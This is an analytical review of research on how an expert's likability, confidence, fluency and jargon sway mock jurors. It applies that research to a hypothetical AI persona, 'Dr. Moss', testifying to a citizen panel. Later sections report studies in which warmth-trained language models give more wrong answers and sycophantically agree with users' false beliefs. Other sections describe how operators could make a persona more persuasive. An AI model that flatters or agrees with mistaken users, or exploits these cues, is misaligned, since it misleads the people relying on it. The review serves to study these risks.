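| Version of the expert | Study 1, strong evidence | Study 1, weak evidence | Study 2, strong evidence | Study 2, weak evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
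| Likable | 84.5 | 62.7 | 80.6 | 66.9 |
| Neutral | – | – | 83.5 | 62.8 |
| Unlikable | 72.8 | 47.9 | 69.1 | 53.2 |

In Study 1, likability added 11.7 points when the evidence was strong (84.5 minus 72.8) and 14.8 when it was weak (62.7 minus 47.9), about 13 on average. Evidence quality added 21.8 points with the likable expert and 24.9 with the unlikable one, about 23 on average. Likability therefore mattered a little more than half as much as quality, but that ratio depends on how much the researchers varied each factor. Their strong and weak experts differed on all eight attributes, a sharper contrast than most real panels will hear. If two experts differed on only one or two attributes, a 13-point advantage in likability might cancel the difference.

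Likability did not clearly make jurors worse at telling strong evidence from weak. The gap between their responses to strong and weak evidence was about 3 points smaller with the likable expert, a difference that chance could easily produce. But only 50 to 57 people read each version, and the results are also consistent with a true reduction of up to about 16 points, so they don't show that likability doesn't impair jurors' judgment of quality.

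### A penalty without a matching bonus

In Study 2, the difference seems to come from jurors marking down the unlikable expert rather than marking up the likable one. Averaged over strong and weak evidence, the unlikable expert scored about 12 points below the neutral one. The likable expert scored only 0.3 points above the neutral one, give or take about 8 points.

Study 2 hardly tested whether being especially likable helps an expert, so that question remains open. Smiles and modesty made its likable expert barely more likable than the neutral one, at 40 out of 50 against 38, while the unlikable expert scored 22.5. Younan and Martire suggest that people assume an expert is pleasant until they see otherwise, which leaves little room for improvement.

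The neutral version was also the only one presented entirely in writing. People watched the likable and unlikable experts on video before reading the extra pages. If testimony is more convincing on paper than on video, this difference could have hidden a real advantage for likable experts.

Comparing the two studies makes this less likely. The likable expert in Study 1 also appeared only on paper, and scored 84.5 with strong evidence and 62.7 with weak. The neutral expert in Study 2 scored almost the same, at 83.5 and 62.8. The comparison is only suggestive, because the studies used different groups of people and about a third of the second group were psychology students. Filming the neutral version would answer the question.

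In Study 2, the penalty for being unlikable nearly cancelled a big difference in evidence. An unlikable Yale-trained specialist with 15 hours of interviews scored 69.1, and a likable psychotherapist who had spent half an hour with the defendant scored 66.9. The near tie may not be typical, because in Study 1 the unlikable specialist scored 10 points higher (72.8 against 62.7). Even there, the specialist's lead was less than half of what a likable specialist would have had.

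Some of this penalty may be reasonable. Younan and Martire's studies reduce the earlier confound but don't remove it. In the pages they added, whether the expert admitted limits depended on the quality of the evidence and not on likability, but they also reused the original Alabama testimony, in which the likable expert is more modest about the conclusions. The unlikable expert also refers to "feeble-minded people" who think they know everything, a line the neutral transcript leaves out. A juror who hears that might fairly wonder whether he would notice his own mistakes. We can't assume that an expert who is only shy or brisk would also lose 12 points.

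### Why the sentences hardly changed

The expert's likability made no statistically reliable difference to jurors' sentencing decisions in either study. We might expect a difference if likability changed how much weight jurors gave the testimony. In Study 1, 29 percent of jurors with the likable expert chose death, compared with 35 percent of those with the unlikable one, which is the opposite of what we would expect if jurors were following the expert they liked. In Study 2, the figures were 28 percent for the likable expert, 26 percent for the neutral one and 24 percent for the unlikable one. Younan and Martire asked for likability ratings shortly before the sentencing question, which should have made likability more influential, if anything.

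A choice between death and life can miss a juror who leans further toward death but still chooses life. However, the Alabama researchers also had jurors rate how likely they were to choose each sentence, and likability made no detectable difference to those ratings either. This limitation is therefore unlikely to be the main reason likability had no detectable effect on the choices.

Small samples are a more serious concern. Across Younan and Martire's two studies, 55 of the 193 jurors with a likable expert chose death, as did 58 of the 187 with an unlikable one. These results are consistent with likability changing the share who chose death by anything from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about 7. A large rise is therefore unlikely, but a 5-point shift, which could decide a close vote, would be easy to miss in samples this small. The Alabama experiments had a good chance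 of detecting an effect only if it was larger than about a third of a standard deviation.

Evidence quality had no dependable effect on sentences either. In Study 1, 39 percent of jurors who read strong evidence chose death, compared with 25 percent of those who read weak evidence. A simple comparison of those totals suggests the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but Younan and Martire's analysis, which tested the two factors and their interaction together, found no significant effect. In Study 2 the figures were 27 and 26 percent. The strength of the evidence ought to matter in a hearing about whether a man is dangerous. If even that doesn't reliably change sentences, it is not very reassuring that likability didn't change them.

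The most convincing explanation is that jurors rely on other things, such as their existing views, when they choose a sentence. In the 2009 experiment, students' prior support for the death penalty predicted their sentencing preferences, and the expert's likability did not. Cain and Smith (2025) found a similar pattern in *The Impact of Expert Witness Knowledge on Perceived Credibility*. Their 425 participants read about a man with schizophrenia who pleaded insanity, along with testimony from an expert with either impressive or modest credentials. Participants' existing attitudes toward the insanity defense strongly predicted whether they would accept the plea. Once Cain and Smith accounted for those attitudes, the credentials had no reliable effect.

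Study 1 supports the same conclusion. Each additional point of persuasiveness was associated with about 6 percent higher odds of choosing death. If being persuaded had caused that choice, the 13 extra points of persuasiveness that came with likability should have more than doubled a juror's odds, but no such increase appeared. Perhaps people who already favor the death penalty are more likely to find a prosecution expert convincing, which would explain much of the link.

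This explanation should make us cautious about applying the result to a citizen panel. Many people hold firm views on the death penalty before they hear any witness, but few have a settled opinion about software that helps 911 operators. The panel's decision also involves values, but members' prior attitudes are weaker, so the weight they give to testimony may affect their votes more. Panel members also talk to one another before they vote, which none of these mock jurors did.

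### What to expect from a persona that is pleasant by default

An AI persona will usually be polite unless someone instructs it otherwise. Its closest human equivalent in these experiments is the expert in the neutral transcript, which was courteous and fairly plain, with no smile or eye contact. Readers rated that expert 38 out of 50 for likability and gave the testimony as much weight as the smiling expert's. If people respond to an AI the same way, making Dr. Moss friendlier should add little weight to its testimony. This prediction comes from research on humans, and people may respond differently to warmth from a chatbot, which other experiments have tested directly.

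A polite persona could still have a considerable advantage over a human. Suppose Dr. Moss presents the vendor's audit of Cora, and a county engineer then presents a better, independent one. By late afternoon, the engineer is tired of being asked what an error rate is, and she tells a member that she has already answered the question. If she seems contemptuous, she could lose something like the 12 points that the unlikable expert lost in Study 2, and members might give the two audits similar weight. Dr. Moss would not need to be charming to have this advantage, because it can answer the same question 40 times without sounding irritated.

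Organizers who use several personas could also create the imbalance themselves. If the persona arguing against Cora is a little conceited, members may give its evidence less weight than that of a merely polite persona on the other side. An observer checking the session for excessive charm would find nothing wrong with either persona.

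## Can lay people read demeanor, confidence and fluency correctly?

People detect lies only slightly better than chance. They also rate hesitant speakers as less intelligent and less honest, and a smooth lecture can make them think they learned more than they did. American courts nevertheless assume that watching a witness helps jurors decide what to believe. Federal judges in the Eighth Circuit can instruct jurors to consider a witness's "demeanor upon the witness stand" and "manner of testifying," and California lawyers can request a similar instruction.

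### Telling lies from truths

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. In a typical study, about 40 people each judged 16 statements lasting a little under a minute, half of them true. They relied only on the speaker's words and behavior, without a polygraph or special training.

In the studies Bond and DePaulo reviewed, people correctly judged whether a statement was true or a lie 54 percent of the time on average, when guessing would have given 50. They recognized 61 percent of the true statements but only 47 percent of the lies, because people lean toward believing what they hear. Bond and DePaulo caution against dismissing this ability, since many well-known effects in social psychology are smaller, but a juror with average skill still gets only about four more judgments in every hundred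 right than by guessing.

Seeing the speaker adds little to this small advantage. People who watched a silent video were right 50.5 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for sound alone and 54 percent for sound and picture together. In experiments that compared formats directly, people did not do significantly better with sound and picture than with a written transcript. Few studies used transcripts, so these comparisons could have missed a small benefit from watching. Still, most of what people detect seems to come from the words.

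Nervousness can mislead lay people. When speakers had a strong reason to want to be believed, viewers of silent video judged 47 percent of them truthful, compared with 54 percent of speakers who had little at stake. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people picture a liar as anxious and guilt-ridden, and an honest person who fears disbelief can look the same. A county engineer whose program is under review has good reason to be nervous, while Dr. Moss, the hypothetical simulated expert, would look nervous only if somebody designed it to.

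In a follow-up described in Science News' *Lie defectives*, Bond and DePaulo found that people differ little in their skill at detecting lies and that experienced judges of deception do no better than beginners. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) suggests this is because the real signs of lying are weak. People strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent, and the signs they rely on overlap with the real ones. Teaching a panel to watch for different signs would therefore help little.

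These studies tested quick judgments of strangers, whereas a panel has three weekends and can check a witness's claims against documents and other testimony. The lie-detection results don't suggest that this kind of checking is useless.

### The expert who is sincere and wrong

Even perfect lie detection would miss most of the errors that should worry a panel. For example, an engineer may sincerely believe the results of an audit of Cora, the 911 tool, even though the audit accidentally left out night calls. Her face and voice might show that she believes the results, but not whether the sample was sound.

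Suppose 100 experts each report an error rate, and 20 of the figures are wrong. Two of those 20 experts are lying, and the other 18 believe what they say. A listener who could spot every lie would catch two of the wrong figures and miss 18. A listener with the average accuracy that Bond and DePaulo found would suspect about one of the two liars, along with 38 of the 98 honest experts, 31 of whom have the right figure. Real listeners would probably be less suspicious if lies were this rare, but they would still be looking for lies when most of the wrong figures are honest mistakes.

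Demeanor is even less useful with a simulated expert, because a company can mislead the panel through the documents and instructions it gives the model, and the panel never sees the employee who wrote them.

### Sounding sure

Many people take confidence as a sign that a speaker knows the answer. Cramer, Brodsky and DeCoster (2009), in *Expert Witness Confidence and Juror Personality*, tested this on 299 students with the testimony about future violence used in the likability experiments. Two men each played the expert at three levels of confidence:

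- At the low level, his voice shook, he corrected himself, and he asked the lawyer to repeat questions.
- At the medium level, he spoke steadily and said he was "reasonably certain."
- At the high level, he spoke loudly and fast, leaned forward and said he was "certain."

The students found the medium version the most credible, followed by the high version, which was somewhat less credible, and then the low version. They rated the expert about equally confident in the medium and high versions, but less likable and less trustworthy in the high one. Cramer and his colleagues suspect that the students took the expert's refusal to admit any doubt as cockiness.

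If so, the students' reaction was reasonable. Nobody can be certain that a particular man will be violent, so an expert who claims to be certain has made a more forceful but weaker argument. The penalty for the shaky version is harder to defend, because a quivering voice may mean that the expert doubts his method or just that he dislikes speaking in public.

The experiment does not show whether the expert's manner changed the students' sentences, because Cramer and his colleagues did not report whether sentences differed among the three versions. They did link students' ratings of the expert to the sentences those students chose. Students who rated him as more trustworthy and knowledgeable leaned further toward the death penalty, while ratings of his confidence made no difference once the other ratings were taken into account.

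Confidence would be a useful cue if listeners knew how often an expert is right when he sounds that sure. People can learn this about a weather forecaster because they find out the next day whether it rained. But a panel usually hears an expert once and may not learn for years whether the advice was good. An operator who wanted the most believable version of Dr. Moss would choose the one who speaks with medium confidence.

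### Hedges and hesitation

In the summer of 1974, researchers recorded more than 150 hours of criminal trials in Durham, North Carolina. *The Power of Language* (Conley, O'Barr and Lind, 1978) describes a style of speech in the recordings that the researchers called "powerless." Witnesses who spoke this way hedged ("I think," "sort of"), filled pauses with "uh" and "well," often said "sir," overused words such as "very" and "definitely," and ended statements with a rising pitch, as if asking a question. Poor and less educated witnesses were the most likely to use this style, and women used it more often than men.

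To test its effects, they took the testimony of a real witness who had used the style and had actors record it twice, once with the hedges and hesitations and once with most of them removed. The witness was a friend of a patient who had died shortly after an ambulance collision. In the woman's recordings, the hesitant version had 73 pause-fillers and the direct version had 13. Each of 96 students heard one version, spoken by either a man or a woman, and rated the witness from −5 to +5:

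| Rating | Woman, direct | Woman, hesitant | Man, direct | Man, hesitant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the truth | 3.70 | 1.88 | 4.24 | 2.86 |
| Convincing | 3.00 | 1.65 | 3.52 | 2.09 |
| Competent | 2.61 | 0.85 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Intelligent | 2.57 | −0.23 | 1.80 | 0.18 |

The hesitant speakers received lower ratings on every measure. Listeners may have been responding partly to content, even though Conley and colleagues say both versions gave the same facts. A witness who says "it seems like it was about, uh, twenty minutes" makes a less definite claim than one who says "twenty minutes." A careful listener should notice that difference, but being unsure how long an ambulance took is poor evidence of low intelligence.

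*The Effects of Hedges and Hesitations On Impression Formation* (1987) used a simulated trial and again found that speakers with few hedges and hesitations seemed the most authoritative. Speech style also affected judgments of guilt. Outside the courtroom, early studies found that direct speech improved people's opinion of the speaker but did not establish that it persuaded them. The lower ratings in Durham may therefore not mean that the hesitant witness would have lost the case.

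How lay people read fluency could matter for a panel that hears from residents as well as specialists. A woman who once waited 40 minutes for an ambulance may tell her story haltingly, and Dr. Moss may then present the vendor's figures fluently. The panel is more likely to discount the woman's account, although she knows something about the service that the figures may leave out.

Listeners also notice how the questioner treats a witness. In a second experiment, Conley and colleagues compared witnesses who gave long answers with witnesses whose lawyer drew out the same facts through short questions. Undergraduates rated the male witness's competence at 1.58 when he gave long answers and −0.29 when he gave short ones. Law students rated his two versions almost the same, but they rated the female witness at 2.40 for long answers and 0.18 for short ones. Further analysis suggested that listeners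 had inferred the lawyer's opinion of the witness and adopted it. A chair who lets a persona talk at length but keeps prompting a human engineer might similarly lead panel members to infer that the chair thinks more highly of the persona.

### Jargon, credentials and fees

Cooper and colleagues varied the language and credentials of an expert in a trial about industrial chemicals. A distinguished career made him more persuasive only if he used jargon. In the plain version he said the chemicals caused liver disease in several kinds of animal, while in the jargon version he spoke of "hepatomegaly" and "lymphoid atrophy." Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the two versions conveyed the same information.

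The distinguished expert was more convincing when he was harder to follow. Jurors who heard him use jargon put the chance that the chemicals had caused the cancer at 96 out of 100, while those who heard him speak plainly put it at 53. Cooper and colleagues suggest that people expect an eminent scientist to sound complicated and react badly when he doesn't, though they call this speculation. The groups were small, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

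It isn't certain that the jurors relied on credentials because they failed to understand the testimony. Other people had rated the jargon version as harder to understand, but the jurors answered about 7 of 10 true-or-false questions correctly, with no detectable difference among the juror groups. They may have remembered the claims without being able to judge whether they were sound, and a panel member who can repeat what an expert said has not necessarily evaluated it either.

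Signs of professional success can also count against an expert. Cooper and Neuhaus (2000), in *Hired Gun Effect*, ran three experiments that varied an expert's pay along with his credentials or how often he testified. Mock jurors neither liked nor believed highly paid experts who testified often, and seemed to regard them as hired guns. The third experiment compared simple and complex testimony and found the effect most likely when the testimony was complex. Jurors who can't easily judge the argument apparently look for reasons to distrust the speaker as well as reasons to trust him.

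Money can influence testimony, so it is sensible to ask who pays an expert. But a high fee does not invalidate a sound study, and jurors who could follow the evidence relied less on the fee. A simulated expert might avoid suspicion about fees entirely. Dr. Moss collects no fee and has no history of testifying, so members may not think to ask whether the vendor paid for the software or chose its documents.

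### Why smooth delivery feels like knowledge

People tend to judge a statement as truer when it feels easy to take in, a quality psychologists call processing fluency. In a 1999 experiment by Reber and Schwarz, people were more likely to accept statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" when the print stood out clearly in color from the background. Ease can be a reasonable guide because familiar statements are easier to take in and are often true. It misleads people when it comes from something unrelated to truth, such as the color of the print or the skill of a speaker.

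The jargon result seems to contradict this, since the testimony that was harder to understand was more convincing. But jargon helped only the expert with an impressive career, and may have served as another credential. A persona could combine the two advantages by using a few technical terms in otherwise easy sentences, although no experiment described here has tested this.

Smooth delivery can also mislead people about how much they have learned, which is a particular danger for a panel that is supposed to be studying a subject. In a 2013 experiment, Shana Carpenter and three colleagues showed students a short video of a science lecture, delivered either smoothly or awkwardly. According to Times Higher Education, students who saw the smooth version believed they had learned more, but they barely outperformed the others on a test. They also rated the instructor as better prepared and more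 effective.

The lecture was short, and BPS Research Digest's *Engaging lecturers can breed overconfidence* (2013) points out that an awkward teacher may do more harm over a whole course, because students' minds wander or they stop coming. Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues used a 22-minute lecture, closer to the length of a talk to a panel, in *The effect of instructor fluency on students’ perceptions of instructors* (2016). Students again preferred the fluent instructor, and their test scores did not consistently differ, but the fluent lecture did not make them more confident overall in what they had learned. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues did find greater confidence without greater learning in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*. Fluent delivery reliably improves listeners' opinions of the speaker, but only sometimes makes them overestimate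 what they have learned.

The best-known demonstration is much weaker evidence. In 1973, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired an actor, introduced him as Dr. Myron L. Fox, and had him lecture educators on game theory and the training of physicians. The lecture was lively but full of contradictions and double talk, and the audiences rated it favorably. But the researchers did not compare it with a dull lecture or a sound one, or test whether the audiences had learned anything. The audiences knew little about game theory, and polite people may give an entertaining speaker good marks without believing him. The study shows that experienced professionals can enjoy a nonsensical lecture, but not how much of their approval was due to the delivery.

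### What listeners get right

Jurors do pay attention to content. In 2003, Ivković and Hans published interviews with 55 jurors from seven civil trials, who described weighing both the expert and the testimony. People don't always know what swayed them, so the interviews aren't conclusive, but experiments support the jurors' account. Younan and Martire found that strong evidence was clearly more persuasive than weak evidence. They also describe an earlier experiment on identifying people by the way they walk, in which jurors sensibly paid particular attention to the expert's track record and impartiality and to whether other experts agreed.

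But listeners need to have the information and be able to use it. According to the law professor Valerie Hans, jurors have the most trouble with research methods, statistics and estimates of probability. These make up most of an evaluation of an AI system. A panel may be much better at noticing that the vendor ran its own audit than at noticing that 60 calls are too few to establish an error rate.

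Making experts duller would be a mistake. The plain-language result in Cooper and colleagues' trial suggests that a clear explanation may help listeners judge the argument for themselves. The instructor experiments mostly compared good and bad delivery of the same words, so they don't rule out a benefit from clearer explanations. But an explanation can feel clear to a listener who could not repeat it. Panel members could use a test that BPS Research Digest quotes for students: "can I explain it clearly?"

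### Confident answers from a language model

A language model can easily produce a polished paragraph about almost anything, and a wrong answer may read as well as a right one. Listeners who have learned from conversation that smooth answers tend to come from informed people may wrongly judge a model's answers the same way.

In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed participants a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, with explanations, and asked them to estimate how likely each answer was to be correct. Participants overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

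The models in that study are now old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes on such questions. This may narrow the gap between people's trust and the models' accuracy, but it does not help readers tell which answers are wrong. The participants also worked alone on questions with known answers, whereas a panel discusses what it hears and often faces questions whose answers nobody can look up.

Steyvers and colleagues also found a partial remedy that uses the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, which can indicate how likely an answer is to be right. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect these probabilities, people's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Listeners can therefore make good use of an AI's expressions of doubt, as long as the AI expresses more doubt when it is more likely to be wrong.

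A panel can't tell by listening to Dr. Moss whether the persona is more often right when it sounds sure. Members would need a record of its earlier answers, checked for accuracy and grouped by how sure it sounded. If 90 of 100 answers it called "very likely" were correct, they would have reason to take the phrase seriously on similar questions. If only 60 were correct, they should discount it, even when the voice is steady.

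## Are warm AI advisers more persuasive, and are they less accurate?

A warm tone does not reliably make an AI adviser more persuasive. In the experiment closest to a citizen panel's task, it made a chatbot less persuasive unless the chatbot also tailored its answers to the listener. Language models that researchers retrained to sound warm gave more wrong answers and agreed more often with users' mistakes, though a later study disputes how much of this was due to the warmth.

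### The flood-barrier experiment

Yazan and colleagues set their flood-barrier study in Harborview, an invented city where the experts' recommended risk budget would leave less money for other public services. The 407 participants chatted with an assistant built on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Before and after the chat, participants said whether they would approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100.

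Every assistant used the same arguments in the same format: a one-sentence answer, three bullet points and an invitation to reconsider the budget. The warm version also praised the participant's question ("Great question") and added emojis. Separately from tone, about half of the participants got explanations tailored to their job, studies or hobbies, so a cook might have read an analogy about oven temperatures.

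| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts (points) | Initial approvers who switched to rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not tailored | 11.5 | 60% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 | 54% |
| Warm, not tailored | 4.0 | 58% |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 | 56% |

Without tailoring, the warm assistant moved people's confidence about 7 points less than the neutral one. With tailoring, it moved their confidence about 4 points more, a difference that could easily be chance. Averaged over both, warmth lowered persuasion by about 2 points, but the results are consistent with anything from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 2.8. These results don't show that warmth generally makes an assistant less persuasive. The 7-point loss also needs to be replicated, because the study had a good chance of detecting only effects at least about a third larger than that.

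Before the chat, 291 people approved the budget, and afterwards only 136 did. More than half of the initial approvers switched to rejection whichever assistant they talked to, while only 11 of the 116 initial rejecters switched to approval. Neither tone nor tailoring made a detectable difference, and even the plainest assistant would have reversed the result of a vote in Harborview.

### Why the friendlier assistant may have done worse

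Yazan and colleagues offer several explanations but tested none of them. Emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent, as earlier research found for emoticons in formal settings. Praise may have alerted people that the assistant was trying to persuade them. People who want to judge accurately may also prefer a cold but competent source to a warm but less competent one. Participants did rate the neutral, untailored assistant highest for honesty and lack of bias, at 5.1 out of 7 against 4.8 or 4.9 for the others, but a gap that small could be due to chance.

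Participants also found the neutral assistant fairly warm, rating its warmth at 4.5 out of 7, compared with 5.4 for the warm version. This could explain why extra warmth did not increase trust, much as extra charm did little for human experts who were already pleasant. It doesn't explain why warmth would reduce persuasion.

The experiment has limits that matter for a panel. No group reconsidered the budget without a chat, so we can't tell how many people would have changed their minds simply because they were asked again. The assistant had the last word, and the experts could not reply. Harborview is fictional, so a bad decision had no consequences for participants. The arguments were matters of opinion, so the study cannot show whether the assistant made anyone's judgment worse.

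Greetings and emojis are also a limited form of warmth. The kind of personal attention Dr. Moss gives might be more persuasive, or it might make people more suspicious.

Participants who said they knew more about terms such as "hallucination" and "prompt" found the assistant less trustworthy, but they were more likely to reject the budget after talking to it. These self-ratings may partly measure confidence. Even so, organizers can't assume that the panel members who know the most about AI will be the hardest to sway.

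### When warmth does help an adviser

In *The Decision to Verify*, the same three researchers (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found signs of the opposite effect. They gave 199 people a quiz of six hard factual questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot showed each person three right answers and three wrong ones. For the warm version, the researchers had the chatbot rewrite its neutral answers to begin with "Amazing question!" and end with a friendly offer of more help. Participants could search the web before choosing one of four options.

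When the chatbot was wrong, a warm tone roughly doubled the odds that a person would agree with it (p = .030). But warmth raised agreement with right answers by nearly as much (p = .057), so the experiment doesn't show that warmth made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Across all answers, the effect on agreement was not statistically significant (p = .077). Warmth also did not detectably reduce the number of questions people got right when the chatbot was wrong; someone who rejected its answer could still pick another wrong option.

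Many participants never checked, so being able to check did not solve the problem. Of the 199 participants, 63 never visited an ordinary website, while 82 visited at least one for every question. *The Decision to Verify* links whether people checked mainly to how much they already trusted chatbots, and the chatbot's tone made no detectable difference. On a panel, a few habitual checkers could correct the others only if they spoke up.

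Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth helped in the quiz but not in the flood-barrier study because it matters most when people are uncertain. Quiz participants faced obscure questions with money at stake, though only 10 pence per question. In Harborview, participants had read the experts and made a decision before the assistant contradicted them. This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments differed in many other ways. A panel's situation partly resembles both, since members hear several witnesses but may know almost nothing about a technical point when they first ask about it.

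Results also depend on what researchers measure. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Weiyan Shi and others, in which people who found a fundraising chatbot warmer tended to donate more. This correlation does not show that making the chatbot warmer would have raised more money, because people who have just decided to give may rate the chatbot more kindly.

In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) had 64 participants each play an investor, such as a cautious one who wants regular dividends, and discuss possible stocks with an AI adviser. Some participants compared an extroverted adviser with a conscientious one. They preferred the extroverted one, were more satisfied with it and felt more emotional trust in it, although it gave worse advice.

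In this study, the adviser's manner and the quality of its advice changed together. The instructions made the extroverted adviser agreeable and open, but also low in conscientiousness, which may be why its advice was worse. Participants' trust did not reflect the drop in quality. A panel could have the same trouble with a persona instructed to be relaxed and sociable, if the model also handles the evidence in a relaxed way.

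### Matching the adviser to the listener

People tend to like others who resemble them, so an operator might try to match a persona's personality to its audience. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, tested this with 1,000 people in the UK. Each participant talked with a version of GPT-5 for three to five minutes about a question such as whether space exploration is worth the investment. The model played an extrovert or an introvert and argued for or against.

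Matching the model's personality to the participant's did not increase trust. Introverted participants trusted the introverted model less than extroverted participants did, and both groups rated the extroverted model about the same. Participants found the extroverted model warmer (3.4 versus 3.0 on a five-point scale), but it was no more persuasive. Their opinions moved toward the model's position by 0.198 points with the extroverted model and 0.200 with the introverted one.

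Shared opinions mattered much more. Participants rated a model that agreed with them as more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive, but the people who changed their opinions most were those who had disagreed with the model. Some of that change may have happened without any argument, because people who give a strong answer often give a milder one when asked again. Eder and colleagues had no group that skipped the chat to check for this. Still, asking panel members which witness was most persuasive may mainly reveal whom they already agreed with.

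An operator who wants members to trust a persona can therefore have it agree with them, which is simpler than giving it a personality that matches theirs. Language models often agree with people without being told to, and making the models warmer may increase this tendency.

### When warmth changes the answer

People soften hard truths to keep a relationship friendly, and language models learn from what people write. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) therefore suspected that training a model to sound warm would also make it less willing to correct people. They use "sycophancy" to mean a model's tendency to go along with a user's mistaken belief.

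The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies to add empathy, informal language and words such as "we." They instructed it to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then used the rewritten conversations to fine-tune, or further train, five existing models: GPT-4o, two versions of Llama, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b.

The warm and original models answered the same questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4 and 35 percent wrong, depending on the test. The warm models made more errors on all four tests, from 4.9 percentage points more on general knowledge to 8.6 more on medicine. Ibrahim and colleagues also added personal remarks to the questions, and the gap depended on the remark:

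| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief ("I think the answer is London") | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above the average of 7.4 for a plain question. Some errors are also subtler than a false statement. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's 2026 summary of the research, most models confirm that coughing to stop a heart attack is a hoax, while a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response" and leave the reader thinking it could work.

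Panel members will send the kinds of message that caused the most trouble. Suppose a woman on the panel tells Dr. Moss that her father died waiting for an ambulance, and that she thinks Cora, the 911 tool, misclassified the call. If the records show that Cora classified it correctly, a warm persona may still be more likely than a neutral one to agree with her. The other members would then hear a false claim about the tool from a speaker they regard as a specialist. This could damage the panel's judgment as much as distortion would, though it isn't distortion in the strict sense because the evidence itself has changed.

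### Is the warmth to blame?

Fine-tuning on any examples can harm a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether something other than warmth explained the errors. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but this accounted for little of the gap in accuracy. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The researchers also fine-tuned three of the models on cold rewrites of the same conversations, which were direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates were at most 3 points higher than the originals', and sometimes much lower.

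In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small models on nearly 16,000 conversations from the same public collection, using either warm rewrites or the original replies. On the three tests that both teams used, which covered general knowledge, common falsehoods and medicine, the warm models lost an average of 5.9 points of accuracy, while the models trained on the original replies lost 6.3. On this evidence, the fine-tuning itself caused the loss of accuracy.

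Neither comparison is clearly fairer. Cold rewriting makes answers direct as well as unemotional, and directness may protect accuracy. The unchanged replies came from an older version of ChatGPT, and imitating them may have made the newer models worse. Shi and colleagues used only models with about 8 billion parameters, while Ibrahim and colleagues found the effect in much larger ones.

The newer study could reveal little about whether warmth makes models agree with users more. In its sycophancy test, the three models already sided with the user about 95 percent of the time before any fine-tuning, so the rate had little room to rise. Fine-tuning itself may therefore explain a good deal of the extra errors on plain questions, but the finding that warm models agree more with mistaken users still stands.

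Most organizers would create a persona with written instructions rather than by retraining a model, and both teams found that instructions to be warm can reduce accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues found smaller and less consistent losses from instructions than from fine-tuning, but the losses still reached 14 points in one model when users stated false beliefs. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm, its general knowledge score fell from 73 to 62 percent. The same instructions halved a small Llama model's medical reasoning score but raised its mathematics score from 39 to 65 percent, perhaps because the long prompt led it to work step by step. An organizer therefore can't predict the effect on one model from tests of another.

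The wording of the instructions matters too. When Shi and colleagues also told GPT-4o-mini to be warm about feelings and direct about facts, it scored its highest on general knowledge and lost only about 1 point in mathematics. So a persona may be able to comfort the grieving woman and still tell her what the records show.

If warmth makes wrong answers both more common and easier to accept, the two effects multiply. Suppose a neutral adviser gives 10 wrong answers in 100, and people accept half of them. A warm version might give 17 wrong answers, in line with the average Ibrahim and colleagues found. If its tone also doubled the odds of acceptance, as in the quiz, people would accept about 11 wrong answers instead of 5. The starting figures are invented and both effects are uncertain, but a study that measures only one of them could miss much of the harm.

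These accuracy experiments used older models. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent ones, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and found that they were often sycophantic but rarely cold. Instructions to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic, but seven also became significantly more likely to give cold replies. About half of the new cold replies were serious failures. Explicitly allowing warmth did not always fix this. Dr. Moss might give better answers but be less likable if the organizer asks only for accuracy, and mock jurors gave less weight to good evidence when they disliked the expert who presented it.

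## Does AI persuade by manner or by the amount of information?

In text conversations, AI persuades mainly by supplying a lot of relevant information, and its manner seems to matter much less. But people are bad at telling true claims from false ones, and a fast model can make far more claims than anyone has time to check.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, a listener rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader (typically for 14 minutes), and rated it again. Nobody told listeners whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence.

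The table shows how much each kind of human persuader swayed listeners, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much more the AI swayed them.

| Persuaders | Preparation | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | Four rounds of competition | 7.2 | 5.6 |
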